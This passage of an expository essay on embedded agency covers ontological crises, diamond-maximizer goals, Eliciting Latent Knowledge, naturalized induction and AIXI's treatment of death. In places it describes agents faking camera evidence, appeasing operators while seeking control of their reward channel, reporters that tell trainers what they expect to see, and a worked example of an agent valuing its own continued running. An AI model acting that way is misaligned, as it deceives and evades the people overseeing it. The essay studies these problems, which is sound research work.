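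### A corridor with one more place

De Blanc works through a much smaller case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that place has a value of 1 and the others 0. The agent then learns that the corridor has five places.

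Each model consists of matrices. A transition matrix for each action gives the probability of moving from one place (the column) to another (the row), and a sensor matrix gives the probability of each reading in each place. In the four-place model, the transition matrices are $T_0^L$ for stepping left and $T_0^R$ for stepping right, and the sensor matrix is $A_0$. Nothing in this corridor happens by chance, so every entry is 0 or 1, and a short table holds the same information:

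| Place | Stepping left leads to | Stepping right leads to | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Left end |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Neither end |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | Neither end |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Right end |

The five-place model, with matrices $T_1$ and $A_1$, follows the same pattern with an extra place in the middle.

To carry its goal over, the agent needs a map $\phi$ that assigns each new place a probability distribution over the old places. The value of a new place is then the average value of the old places, weighted by that distribution. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled, and to be nearly exact when the models are nearly the same.

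He therefore adds a second map $\psi$, from old places to new ones, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. To predict a step in the new corridor, the agent can translate its position into the old model, take the step there and translate the result back. This should come close to the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. The sensor readings should also match. The best pair of maps minimizes

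$$\sum_{x}\Big[D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi\big) + D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi\big)\Big] + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi\big)$$

where $x$ runs over the two actions. (The sensor terms follow de Blanc's description, since those in his printed formula don't fit the sizes of the matrices.) $D$ adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each column, which is the extra loss a forecaster suffers on average by using the translated probabilities instead of the correct ones.

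De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. This can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere, and his program found several such solutions. The best of ten runs gave this map:

| New place | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
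| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends match because each has its own sensor reading, but the new middle place has no good counterpart. A step right from there takes the agent to new place 4. The old model starts from an even mixture of old places 2 and 3, so it predicts that the agent ends up at old place 3, with a probability of 0.503, or at the right end. The map back sends old place 3 to new place 4 with a probability of 0.715, so the translated prediction gives the correct answer a probability of only $0.503 \times 0.715$, or 0.36, a loss of about 1.5 bits. De Blanc observes that translating a place into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but the new middle place returns to itself only 28% of the time.

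Each column of the table also gives a translated goal. The agent wanted old place 4, so it reads down the last column and finds a value of 1 for the new right end and 0 everywhere else. De Blanc thought this was the most natural answer, but acknowledged that someone might prefer the place three steps from the left end, which is where the right end used to be.

Now suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second place. New place 2 has a value of 1, and new place 3 has a value of 0.503. Under the old goal, every outcome was worth either 0 or 1. The 0.503 reflects uncertainty about which old place corresponds to new place 3, and the translation has turned that uncertainty into a preference. The agent would prefer a guaranteed spot in place 3 to a fair coin toss between place 2 and the left end, because the toss is worth only 0.5.

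The map translates the goal of standing in the old third place into the goal of standing in new place 4. The old third place was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but in the longer corridor these descriptions refer to different places. A programmer could have meant either. The map's result matches the second description, but the map depends only on what the models predict, and those predictions contain no information about what the programmer meant.

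De Blanc calls his criterion ad hoc and says that it works only for models with finitely many states and isn't practical for large ones. Ten atoms that can each be in ten positions have ten billion joint states, so a map between two models of that size would have $10^{20}$ entries. He leaves open how to handle continuous models and models with different time steps. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) calls De Blanc's paper a preliminary attempt, and asks more generally when changing the number of variables leaves a model's answer the same.

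He also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change. His models represent the agent only as a list of possible actions and a list of possible readings, which he treats as fixed by its body. The method doesn't cover an agent that discovers a second camera, learns that an arm it thought it controlled belongs to another robot, or revises its idea of itself in any other way.

### Diamonds in a world without carbon atoms

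Making as much diamond as possible is a harder goal to translate. It is the test case in both *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) and *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online reference work Arbital. Diamond seems to have a precise definition, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. To set aside other difficulties, the Arbital article gives the agent unlimited computing power, a processor sealed off from the world, and no rivals. The programmers may still not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, or where the agent's model represents them.

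Suppose the programmers know only atomic physics. In the agent's model, every atom is an object with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal counts objects of type 6 bonded to exactly four others of type 6. The agent then discovers protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model contains no objects of type 6, so every outcome in that model scores zero.

The agent keeps acting, because it still gives some probability to worlds with fundamental carbon atoms. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure of the new physics. One plan would make 1,000 tonnes of diamond, but only if the new physics is right. Another would make a gram of diamond, but only if the new physics is wrong. Under the old goal, the first plan scores zero and the second scores an expected millionth of a gram, so the agent chooses the second.

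An agent that can't consider nuclear physics does no better. Arbital describes AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses are all worlds of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its camera. It then tries to make diamond in the world outside the simulation. Because it gives worlds made of quarks a probability of zero, it chooses as if it didn't care about anything that happens in them.

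### Goals about what the camera shows

A goal stated in percepts avoids the crisis, as de Blanc notes, because the possible percepts stay the same when the model changes. AIXI's goal of maximizing reward is one example. But the programmers want diamonds, and pictures of diamonds are usually easier to produce. Soares describes an agent that gets rewards when its video feed shows smiling faces. A capable agent with this goal would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there.

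Letting people hand out the rewards only delays the problem. Soares expects a sufficiently capable agent to keep its operators satisfied while looking for a way to control the reward channel. Better cameras don't solve the problem either, because the agent will fake the evidence whenever faking is easier. He cites an experiment where Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers.

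An embedded agent's percepts aren't fixed, because its camera is part of the world and it may replace the camera or add another. The agent then has to decide whether the new signals count as its percepts, which again requires translating an old concept into a new model.

### Looking for carbon in the new model

When an agent with a goal about carbon atoms learns nuclear physics, the commonsense response is to decide that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and to count those nuclei instead. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula that would produce it in general.

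De Blanc's method might find the right match for carbon in a small enough model, because nuclei with six protons behave much as the old carbon atoms did. But it would also have to classify cases the old model didn't distinguish, such as carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, so a map based on predictions would probably count it as carbon. But it slowly decays into nitrogen, so someone who wanted diamonds to last might not want it. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone could know every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still be unsure how much to care about chimpanzees. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions would implicitly make that choice.

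The agent could instead keep a program that searches each new model for something that fits a description. To find diamond, Arbital suggests looking for objects made of six particles of each of three kinds, bound to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. This description is too narrow, because about 1.1% of natural carbon atoms have seven neutrons. Roughly 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would not fit it, either because of their own extra neutron or because of a neighbour's.

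Searching a model for diamonds also works only if the model has recognizable parts. One of AIXI's programs might simulate a universe in which an advanced civilization studies AIXI's data and predicts the next bit. To find diamonds there, the agent would have to decode that universe, then the civilization's thoughts, and then its concept of diamond. Arbital therefore suggests restricting hypotheses to a language of objects, causes and categories that can still express any computable pattern. This may not be enough, because a hypothesis in that language could still describe a computer running an unreadable program.

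Soares proposes that the agent keep labelled examples of diamond from its programmers instead of a description. Each time it finds a better model, it works out again what the labels referred to. He thinks this is promising but that formalizing it will take new ideas. The examples alone don't determine the concept, because pictures labelled "diamond" have many causes in common, including the camera. Arbital adds that a distant superintelligence could try to exploit such an agent by running many simulations of it, so that the simulator would be the most likely cause of its pictures.

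A commenter on Arbital's article doubts that the problem needs special treatment. If an agent learned what "programmer" means from its perceptions, the same learning process should find programmers again after the agent adopts a new physics, and its concept will probably adjust along with its other beliefs. On this view, the difficulty comes from the diamond example, which leads people to write a definition into a particular model by hand. The objection is strong against AIXI-atomic, which nobody would build, but weaker against learned concepts in general, because it assumes that the learning process found the intended concept and will extend it to new cases as the programmers would wish. If diamond is a natural latent, a good enough new model will determine it, but the agent still has to find it and decide whether carbon-14 counts.

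### Goals that stay above the physics

People still valued diamonds after the discovery of atomic nuclei. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that human values can survive radical changes in low-level beliefs because everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models. A jeweller, for example, can recognize diamonds by their hardness and sparkle without a definition of carbon. De Blanc's temperature agent would also be safer if it understood temperature as whatever thermometers measure.

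In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai (2012) writes that, as far as he can tell, people keep their old ontology and goals and just add rules for using the new physics in limited circumstances. An engineer might use quantum mechanics to design a chip, then think of her car as a solid object when she drives home. This works as long as the new physics doesn't affect what she cares about. But it gives her no way to evaluate a state of the world that only the new model can describe, and Dai says we have little idea how to translate our goals fully into the new model.

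Some people are distressed because they can't see how love or people could exist in a universe of atoms. Arbital interprets this distress as a failure to translate between the two descriptions. On this reading, the person's desires attach to the brain's built-in way of representing other people, and a description in terms of atoms doesn't trigger that representation. An agent that cares only about fundamental carbon has a similar problem with diamonds made of protons and neutrons.

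High-level models can change too, and Demski and Garrabrant would like a theory of what happens to values when they do. In 1863 the mineralogist Alexis Damour found that the stone people called jade was two different minerals, so a collector who wanted only true jade had to decide whether to want one or both. Sometimes the new model no longer contains the object of a goal. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that depended on it. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that such cases are too varied for one solution. It treats changes in a model's level of detail as a separate category, which would include the corridor and the carbon atoms. A goal of finding a sister who turns out not to exist needs a different response, because a more detailed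 model still wouldn't contain her.

An artificial agent might also face a crisis long before it discovered new physics. According to Arbital, it would probably first find a more efficient way to represent diamonds in its model. A goal written for the old representation would then stop working, just as it does when the model's physics changes. To repair the goal, the agent would have to find a function, like $\tau$ in the last section, that connects the two representations.

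### Treating the goal as uncertain

An agent that doesn't know what its goal means in the new model could assign probabilities to different readings. How much this matters depends on how much the model has changed. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong contrasts a repainted car, which is obviously still a car, with extreme changes in ontology, where it may be really unclear what to do.

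Suppose the diamond maximizer assigns probability 0.7 to the reading that all carbon counts and 0.3 to the reading that carbon-14 doesn't. It can make either 100 tonnes of carbon-14 diamond or 60 tonnes of ordinary diamond. On average the first option is worth 70 tonnes and the second 60, so an agent that maximizes the average makes the carbon-14 diamond and has a 30% chance of producing nothing of value. An agent that chose the option with the better worst case would make the ordinary diamond.

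The agent can do better by asking the programmers which reading is right before it acts. If they tell it, it can expect $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 60 = 88$ tonnes, 18 more than without asking. Arbital also recommends asking, especially when the readings call for different strategies. In the corridor, an agent whose goal is to stand in the second place could ask about the new middle place before settling for it at half value.

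An agent that asks its programmers for help must first find them, and its concept of a programmer can fail in the same way as its goal. If it defines a programmer as a thing made of carbon atoms, it may find none once it models the universe as quantum fields. The agent also has to work out which questions to ask. Soares imagines a system that learns about human happiness from examples and spends two weeks asking its operators about wind patterns and differences in elevation. The operators have lost interest by the time it asks whether happy people need brains.

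A person in an ontological crisis has nobody to ask what their goal meant. Learning more physics won't help the jade collector find out which mineral he wanted, and he may never have had a preference between them. If he didn't, there is no fact for him to assign probabilities to, and he has to choose. Readers of Dai's post asked whether anyone had ever come through an ontological crisis successfully, and what success would mean.

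### Values about things nobody sees

Even if the programmers are available, their answers may depend on too little information. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but nothing in the pictures draws attention to it. He would rank that world about equal to an otherwise similar one without the genocide, though he would much prefer the second. His values concern latent variables rather than pictures, so an AI that learned only from his rankings would learn what makes pictures look good.

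The AI may have a better model of the world than the person whose goal it acts on, and the latent variables in the person's model may not match anything in the AI's. This is de Blanc's problem, except that the old and new models belong to different agents. The person keeps the old model, while the AI has to pursue the person's goal using the new one.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, turns this into a problem about training. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor's internal state could then represent the theft, even though the video it forecasts looks normal. The humans therefore train another part, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions, such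 as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They can score its answers only when they think they know the truth.

Two different reporters would get perfect scores in training. A direct translator reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video is misleading, which is when the humans need the reporter. If the training data includes such a case, the humans will label it wrongly and the simulator will score higher than the translator.

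Favouring simpler reporters would help if translating were simpler than simulating a person. But translation gets more complicated the further the predictor's ontology is from the human one, while simulating a person stays roughly as difficult. Christiano, Cotra and Xu went through a series of training strategies and described a case in which each could fail.

Researchers have since tried easier versions of the problem on language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues searched a model's internal activity for a signal that behaves like truth, in that it gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) showed that many features unrelated to knowledge also meet this condition. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language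 Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer.

People can check the answers in all of these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about a model whose concepts have no human counterparts. Whether such a model could exist was still an open question in 2026, when Levine asked mathematicians his question about translatable variables.

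### When "I" picks out several processes

An agent's goal may also mention the agent. Suppose its goal is to keep running, and its self-model describes it as a single program that is either on or off. It then learns that two processes on separate machines do its work together, and that either could carry on alone. The old goal now has at least three possible translations:

| Meaning of "I keep running" | Both run | One runs | Neither runs |
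|---|---|---|---|
| At least one process runs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both processes run | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The share of processes that run | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three readings give the old values when both processes are on or both are off, the only cases the old self-model could describe. But they lead to different choices. Suppose the agent must either switch off one process or toss a fair coin that will leave both running or neither. The coin toss is worth 0.5 under every reading. Switching off one process is worth 1 under the first reading, so the agent should do that. It is worth 0 under the second, so the agent should toss the coin. Under the third, the two options are equally good.

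The responses to the diamond problem are less useful here. A goal about percepts doesn't avoid the question, because the agent has to know whose percepts count. A map like de Blanc's might assign the mixed case a value of about 0.5, as it did for the new middle place in the corridor, but that would mean adopting the third reading without a reason. If the agent has programmers, it can ask them what they wanted to keep running. But each process might take "I" to mean only itself, and then two processes with identically worded goals would want different things.

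People may face a version of this too. Dai suggests that puzzles about the nature of selfishness are ontological crises, since a selfish person's goal refers to a self that a physical description of the world doesn't single out. This rarely matters in ordinary life, because each person has one body and one continuous stream of memories, so different meanings of "I" nearly always refer to the same person.

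That is less true of present AI systems. For a language model, "I" might mean one conversation, the trained network behind many conversations, or the character that the network plays. Kulveit (2025), in *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology*, argues that AIs don't need to hold a narrow idea of the self as a single instance, but that they may come to do so because people shape them to be like humans. If he is right, some of these systems could acquire goals about a self that poorly matches anything in an accurate model of how they run. They would then have to decide what those goals meant, without the single body that makes the question easy for people.

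## A robot that must find itself in its model of the world

An agent that wonders which process in its model is "I" has at least found some candidates. AIXI's hypotheses don't contain any. Naturalized induction is the problem of learning world-models that do. Bensinger, in *Naturalized Induction*, a series of posts that he began in 2013, introduces the problem with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai sees a stream of colours and has to predict the next one. So far it has seen this, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta:

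CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

### Colours and tiles

A predictor that models only the stream, such as Solomonoff's, searches for a rule that continues the letters. The second and fourth groups match, so it might predict that the fifth will match the first or the third. It doesn't need a model of what produces the colours.

Cai instead supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. Every tile is black, white or gray, and changes according to the tiles beside it. Cai senses its four neighbours in the order south, west, north, east, so each group of letters is one look at its surroundings. The odd colour is the third one in the third group. The northern tile looked cyan then, but yellow at every other time. Two hypotheses explain this:

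| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| What the colours mean | Cyan is black, yellow is white and magenta is gray. | The same, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan. |
| How the tiles change | Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white one and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it has a third white neighbour. | Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades. |
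| Next four colours | CYCM | CMCM |

Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours. Under A, the northern tile turned black, while under B it turned gray and Cai misperceived it. B also puts a gray tile in the north-west corner, where Cai can't see it. When a gray tile has two white neighbours, B's rule turns both neighbours gray, so B predicts that the western tile is about to look magenta. A predicts that it will stay yellow, so the second of the next four colours will decide between them.

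The first row of the table contains two bridge hypotheses, which link an agent's experiences to physical states in its model. Cai needs one to test its model, because the model describes tiles and its evidence consists of colours. A has the simpler bridge, but B has the simpler physics. An agent has to count the complexity of both. If it ignored the complexity of its bridges, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some elaborate experience. If it cared only about simple bridges, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own experiences.

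### Covering the lens

Suppose a robot also sees a stream of colours. Its model of the room contains a coloured lamp, a camera on the robot's body and a second camera on the wall. According to one bridge hypothesis, its colours come from the body camera. According to the other, they come from the wall camera. The second takes three more bits to describe, so a Solomonoff-style prior favours the body camera by $2^3$ to 1, or 8 to 1. (The same rule can give less weight to observers whose place in the world takes longer to describe, which matters once an agent has copies.)

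The robot now covers the lens of the body camera, and the colours keep coming. If it sees through the body camera, the chance of this is 1.5%, because the cover might slip. If it sees through the wall camera, the chance is 96%, which allows for an unrelated fault. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these chances:

$$\frac{8}{1} \times \frac{0.015}{0.96} = \frac{1}{8}$$

The probability of the wall camera has risen from 1/9 to 8/9. If the robot repeats the test with a new cover and gets the same result, the odds become 512 to 1 for the wall camera. The lamp, the cameras and the laws of physics are the same under both hypotheses, so the robot has learned only how it is connected to them.

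If the robot's programmers had built in the first bridge as a certainty, no evidence could have overturned it, and the robot would have had to explain the colours with strange physics, such as light that passes through covers. Programmers also can't be sure that a bridge will stay correct, since an engineer might later rewire the cameras.

Bridges can also link an agent's decisions to its movements, or its thoughts to its hardware. A robot that examined its own chips under a microscope might see two voltages and still have to work out which one it experiences as a 1. People had a similar problem. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and people learned what their own brains do by studying other people's. Cai has barely started to link its thoughts to its hardware. It represents itself as one black tile, which is far too simple to do Cai's reasoning, so either that reasoning happens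 outside the grid or the grid has much more detail than Cai thinks.

### An anvil on the head

A predictor that models only the stream could learn that the colours continue after it covers the lens, without any idea of what a lens is. But it has trouble with actions that would destroy its own computer. Critics of AIXI say that a robot built on its principles might drop an anvil on its head to see what happens, because nothing in its model corresponds to the head. *Naturalized Induction* lists formalizing this "anvil problem" as one of the field's tasks. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, similarly warn that an agent may take very risky actions if it doesn't recognize that something outside it could alter its computer or memory.

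A program can output no reward at every step after the anvil falls, so AIXI does have hypotheses that make dropping it a terrible idea. But it can't test them, because the robot won't survive to learn from the result. It would learn from smaller accidents, for example that a knock to the camera blurs the picture.

Even a program that simulates the room perfectly needs extra code, which acts as a bridge hypothesis, to read AIXI's percepts off the simulated camera. Once the anvil has flattened the camera, that code might print zeros, print nonsense, or continue as though the camera were intact. AIXI has seen nothing so far that would show which of these the code will do.

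### Missing probability as death

Some of AIXI's programs stop printing, which leaves the same kind of missing probability that an adversary could use against joint AIXI. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret it as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. After history $h$ and action $a$, that chance is

$$L_\nu(h a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h a)$$

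where $\nu(e \mid ha)$ is the probability of receiving percept $e$ next. An agent in this theory acts only after it receives a percept, so if no percept comes, it never acts again. Martin and colleagues prove that such an agent makes the same choices as one that expects to enter a state from which it can never leave and in which every reward is zero. It can therefore take death into account without having any explicit concept of it.

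Oddly, whether the agent avoids or seeks death depends on where its designers set zero on the reward scale. Suppose the agent knows its environment and receives a reward of 0.4 for each step it stays alive, while death gives 0. It will avoid certain death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, each step alive gives −0.6 but death still gives 0, so the agent kills itself as soon as it can. The same subtraction makes no difference to an agent whose probabilities add up to one. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this effect as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself once it became capable enough, though they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

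AIXI also grows more confident that it is safe the longer it survives, even when it is in danger. Suppose that every step carries a 10% risk of death, and that AIXI starts out giving equal weight to this environment and to a safe but otherwise identical one. Each time it survives, the odds it gives the risky environment are multiplied by 0.9. After 20 steps, it gives that environment a probability of only 11%. Only its death would be evidence for the risky environment, and AIXI can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that, if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the danger on the path it actually takes falls to zero.

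This applies only to risks that AIXI has run. If it has never jumped off a cliff, it learns nothing about cliffs from having survived, and it can go on believing that a jump would kill it. The same is true of an anvil it has never dropped, so whether it ever drops the anvil depends on how much probability happens to be missing after that action.

### Three readings of the same gap

The missing probability isn't guaranteed to be large. It comes from programs that stop printing but run forever, and they don't have to stop printing when a real computer would break. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They propose treating it as total ignorance, on the grounds that a program that stops printing has stopped making predictions.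 The agent then works with a credal set, which here contains every probability distribution that divides the missing probability among the possible futures.

An agent with a credal set needs a rule for choosing between plans. Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule, under which the agent judges each plan by the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan. A third possibility is to normalize, as Solomonoff did, and ignore the programs that have stopped.

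They give an example in which the choice of reading matters. An agent can take action 1, which is safe and gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. The table compares always taking action 1 with always taking action 2.

| What the missing probability means | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
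|---|---|---|
| The agent dies and gets nothing more. | 1 | 2/3 |
| The agent knows nothing about what follows and assumes the worst. | 1 | 4/3 |
| Nothing, so the agent normalizes. | 1 | 2 |

Under the death reading, the agent prefers the safe action. The pessimist prefers the risky one, because the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst future it can imagine gives a reward of 1 at every step. If the lowest reward were 0, the pessimist's values would be the same as under the death reading. The normalizing agent ignores the danger.

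Wyeth and Hutter show that the pessimistic values can be easier for a computer to approximate, but they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. The reply to the anvil objection therefore only partly succeeds. AIXI's mathematics can represent death, but the designers decide how, and AIXI may still be wrong about which actions lead to it.

### Stating the problem from inside

Soares wanted a definition of naturalized induction as exact as Solomonoff's definition of prediction. For an agent inside its world, the definition would have to answer the three questions from MIRI's 2014 agenda.

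The first question is which worlds to test an agent on. Most programs don't contain the agent, so testing it on all of them would be strange. But nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The test worlds also have to include the real one, and we may be wrong about its physics, as earlier scientists were when they thought it was Newtonian.

The second question is how to score the agent. Solomonoff's predictor earns a score for each bit, but a robot can also build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict. A robot that painted every surface cyan would soon predict colours very well, but it isn't clear that the robot should get credit for this. The third question is how to weight the possible worlds by simplicity, which may be difficult if they aren't all programs for one standard machine.

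Soares also describes a game that AIXI's framework can't express. A box holds ten prizes. Each agent may take one, or get all ten by cracking the box open, which requires a very long computation. The box has a thermometer, and if the agent's computer gets too hot, the box destroys all the prizes. Suppose one robot already has the result of that computation in its memory and another has to search for it. Both take the same action, but the first gets ten prizes and the second overheats and gets none. In AIXI's hypotheses, the environment responds only to the agent's actions, but here the outcome also depends on how the agent arrived at them.

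A reader of Soares's blog post about the paper asked whether sensors that measured the computer's heat would solve this. They would help the robot notice that heat tends to come before the loss of the prizes. But the heat comes from the robot's own thinking, which isn't one of the actions in its hypotheses, so it still couldn't represent the cause.

### An agent made of bits

Orseau and Ring had already proposed a framework in which thinking is a physical process like any other. They reach it in two steps. In the first, the environment holds the agent's code and memory and can rewrite both, but a separate computer with unlimited power runs the code. The agent can propose its next program, but the environment determines what that program will be. In the second step, there is no separate computer, and the environment also runs the code.

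The agent is now a string of bits. The best agent is the starting string $\pi_1$, of at most some fixed length, that has the highest value, where

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_{<t}$ is the history of the bits before step $t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability that the environment turns them into $\pi_t$ next. The utility function $u$ scores the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no separate symbols for actions and percepts, because everything the agent does or undergoes is a change in the bits.

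Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like Cai's. The agent is a square of cells, and one pattern inside it is its "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart keeps its shape. Other patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid and can destroy the heart. A simple starting pattern with a 10% chance of losing its heart at each step would last about ten steps on average. A pattern that detects gliders and moves out of their way might reduce the risk to 1% and last about a hundred steps, so it ranks higher under the formula. An anvil fits the same framework as another thing that can overwrite the bits.

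In a setting this general, the environment can read the agent's code, so for any agent there is some environment that always gives that agent no reward and every other agent the full reward. No agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in every environment. The agent's boundary may also become unclear, because after the first step its cells can drift or mix with their surroundings. Orseau and Ring leave open which part of the computation is the agent and what it means for the agent to die.

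Demski and Garrabrant object that the formula takes the position of an extremely intelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and picks an agent to put into it. An embedded agent can't take that position. Soares points out that somebody has to supply $\rho$, which already expresses our beliefs about the environment, so the framework does little to explain how an agent should form such beliefs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* grants that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubts that a theory with so few assumptions can be useful.

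Orseau and Ring could answer that their designers are ordinary programmers, who are also part of the environment, and that choosing the first string of bits is what programmers do. That answers part of the first objection, but it doesn't help with $\rho$. The formula ranks a pattern that learns about gliders higher if learning keeps its heart intact, but it doesn't specify how the pattern should learn.

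In this setting, an agent that regards its future versions as part of the environment may also put off an important task because it concludes that a later version will do it. If every later version reasons the same way, none of them ever does the task. Fallenstein and Soares studied this problem in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2014).

### Which event is the robot's action?

Demski and Garrabrant credit Caspar Oesterheld (2017) with the remark that naturalized induction involves a mismatch of types between mental and physical things. Decision theories inherit this mismatch because they compare what would happen if "I" did one thing or another, while a physical model contains only events such as voltages, turning motors and moving fingers. Before the robot can use such a model to choose, something has to determine which of these events count as its action. Soares likewise asks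 how to locate any embedded agent in its environment and how to identify what it could have done.

Suppose the robot can take a sure reward of 0.95 or reach for a button that gives a reward of 1, and its arm misses the button one time in ten. If its action is the signal it sends to the arm, reaching is worth 0.9 and it should take the sure reward. If its action is the finger pressing the button, reaching seems to be worth 1, so the robot will reach for the button and get 0.9 on average.

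The robot must identify which event is its action under both of the main decision theories, either to treat that event as evidence (evidential theory) or to imagine changing it (causal theory). The signal seems a better choice than the finger's movement, because the robot controls it more directly. But the program that produced the signal is more direct still, and choosing it would also involve every other machine that runs the same program, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The robot can learn from experience how often its signals move the finger, but not where its action begins.

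### Whether the bridge is the right idea

The robot that covered its lens had a record of its experiences, a separate model of the room, and a bridge between the two. Demski and Garrabrant doubt this is the right structure, and say it certainly isn't how they imagine babies learning. They also say the philosopher Thomas Nagel would call these hypotheses "views from nowhere", because each describes a world as if from outside and only then adds the agent's place in it.

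A reader of Bensinger's posts raised a related worry about where the bridge begins. In an AI made of gears and pulleys, no physical line separates the gears that think from the rest. Describing some of them as processing information may be convenient, but the division seems to exist only in the description. A bridge that starts from "the agent's internal states" assumes this division.

This is a good reason not to build a fixed boundary into an agent, particularly one that may later add a camera or replace its computer. It is a weaker reason to have no bridge at all. Without a rule connecting tiles with colours, Cai couldn't have told hypothesis A from hypothesis B. A theory without bridges needs some other way for experience to count as evidence about the world. Infra-Bayesian physicalism looks for the agent among the computations that the universe runs. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism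 with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses it as an approach to naturalized induction.

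## Locating an agent by the computations the universe runs

The robot that covered its lens needed a rule to connect its colours to one of two cameras. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, has no separate rule of this kind. The agent knows its own program, and it asks whether a possible universe runs that program and with which inputs. The hard part is defining what it means for a universe to run a program. Kosoy and Appel's definition works only for an agent that leaves some probabilities open, so the theory starts from a different kind of belief. (Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism".)

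### Beliefs that leave a probability open

An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions (a credal set) instead of the single distribution a Bayesian agent has. Like Wyeth and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it chooses the plan whose worst case within the set is best. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, describes the full theory's beliefs as a generalization of credal sets.

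The agent that thought a fair coin had to land heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time was nearly sure of 2/3 whenever heads was well ahead. It would then have paid 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads, losing 10 cents a ticket on average. An infra-Bayesian agent could allow every probability from 1/3 to 2/3 without favouring any of them. In the worst case the ticket is worth about 33 cents on average, so this agent buys it at 30 cents and refuses it at 60. At 30 cents it gains at least 3 cents a ticket on average, whatever the coin's real bias within that range. But it also refuses the ticket at 45 cents, when buying it would gain 5 cents on average because the coin is fair.

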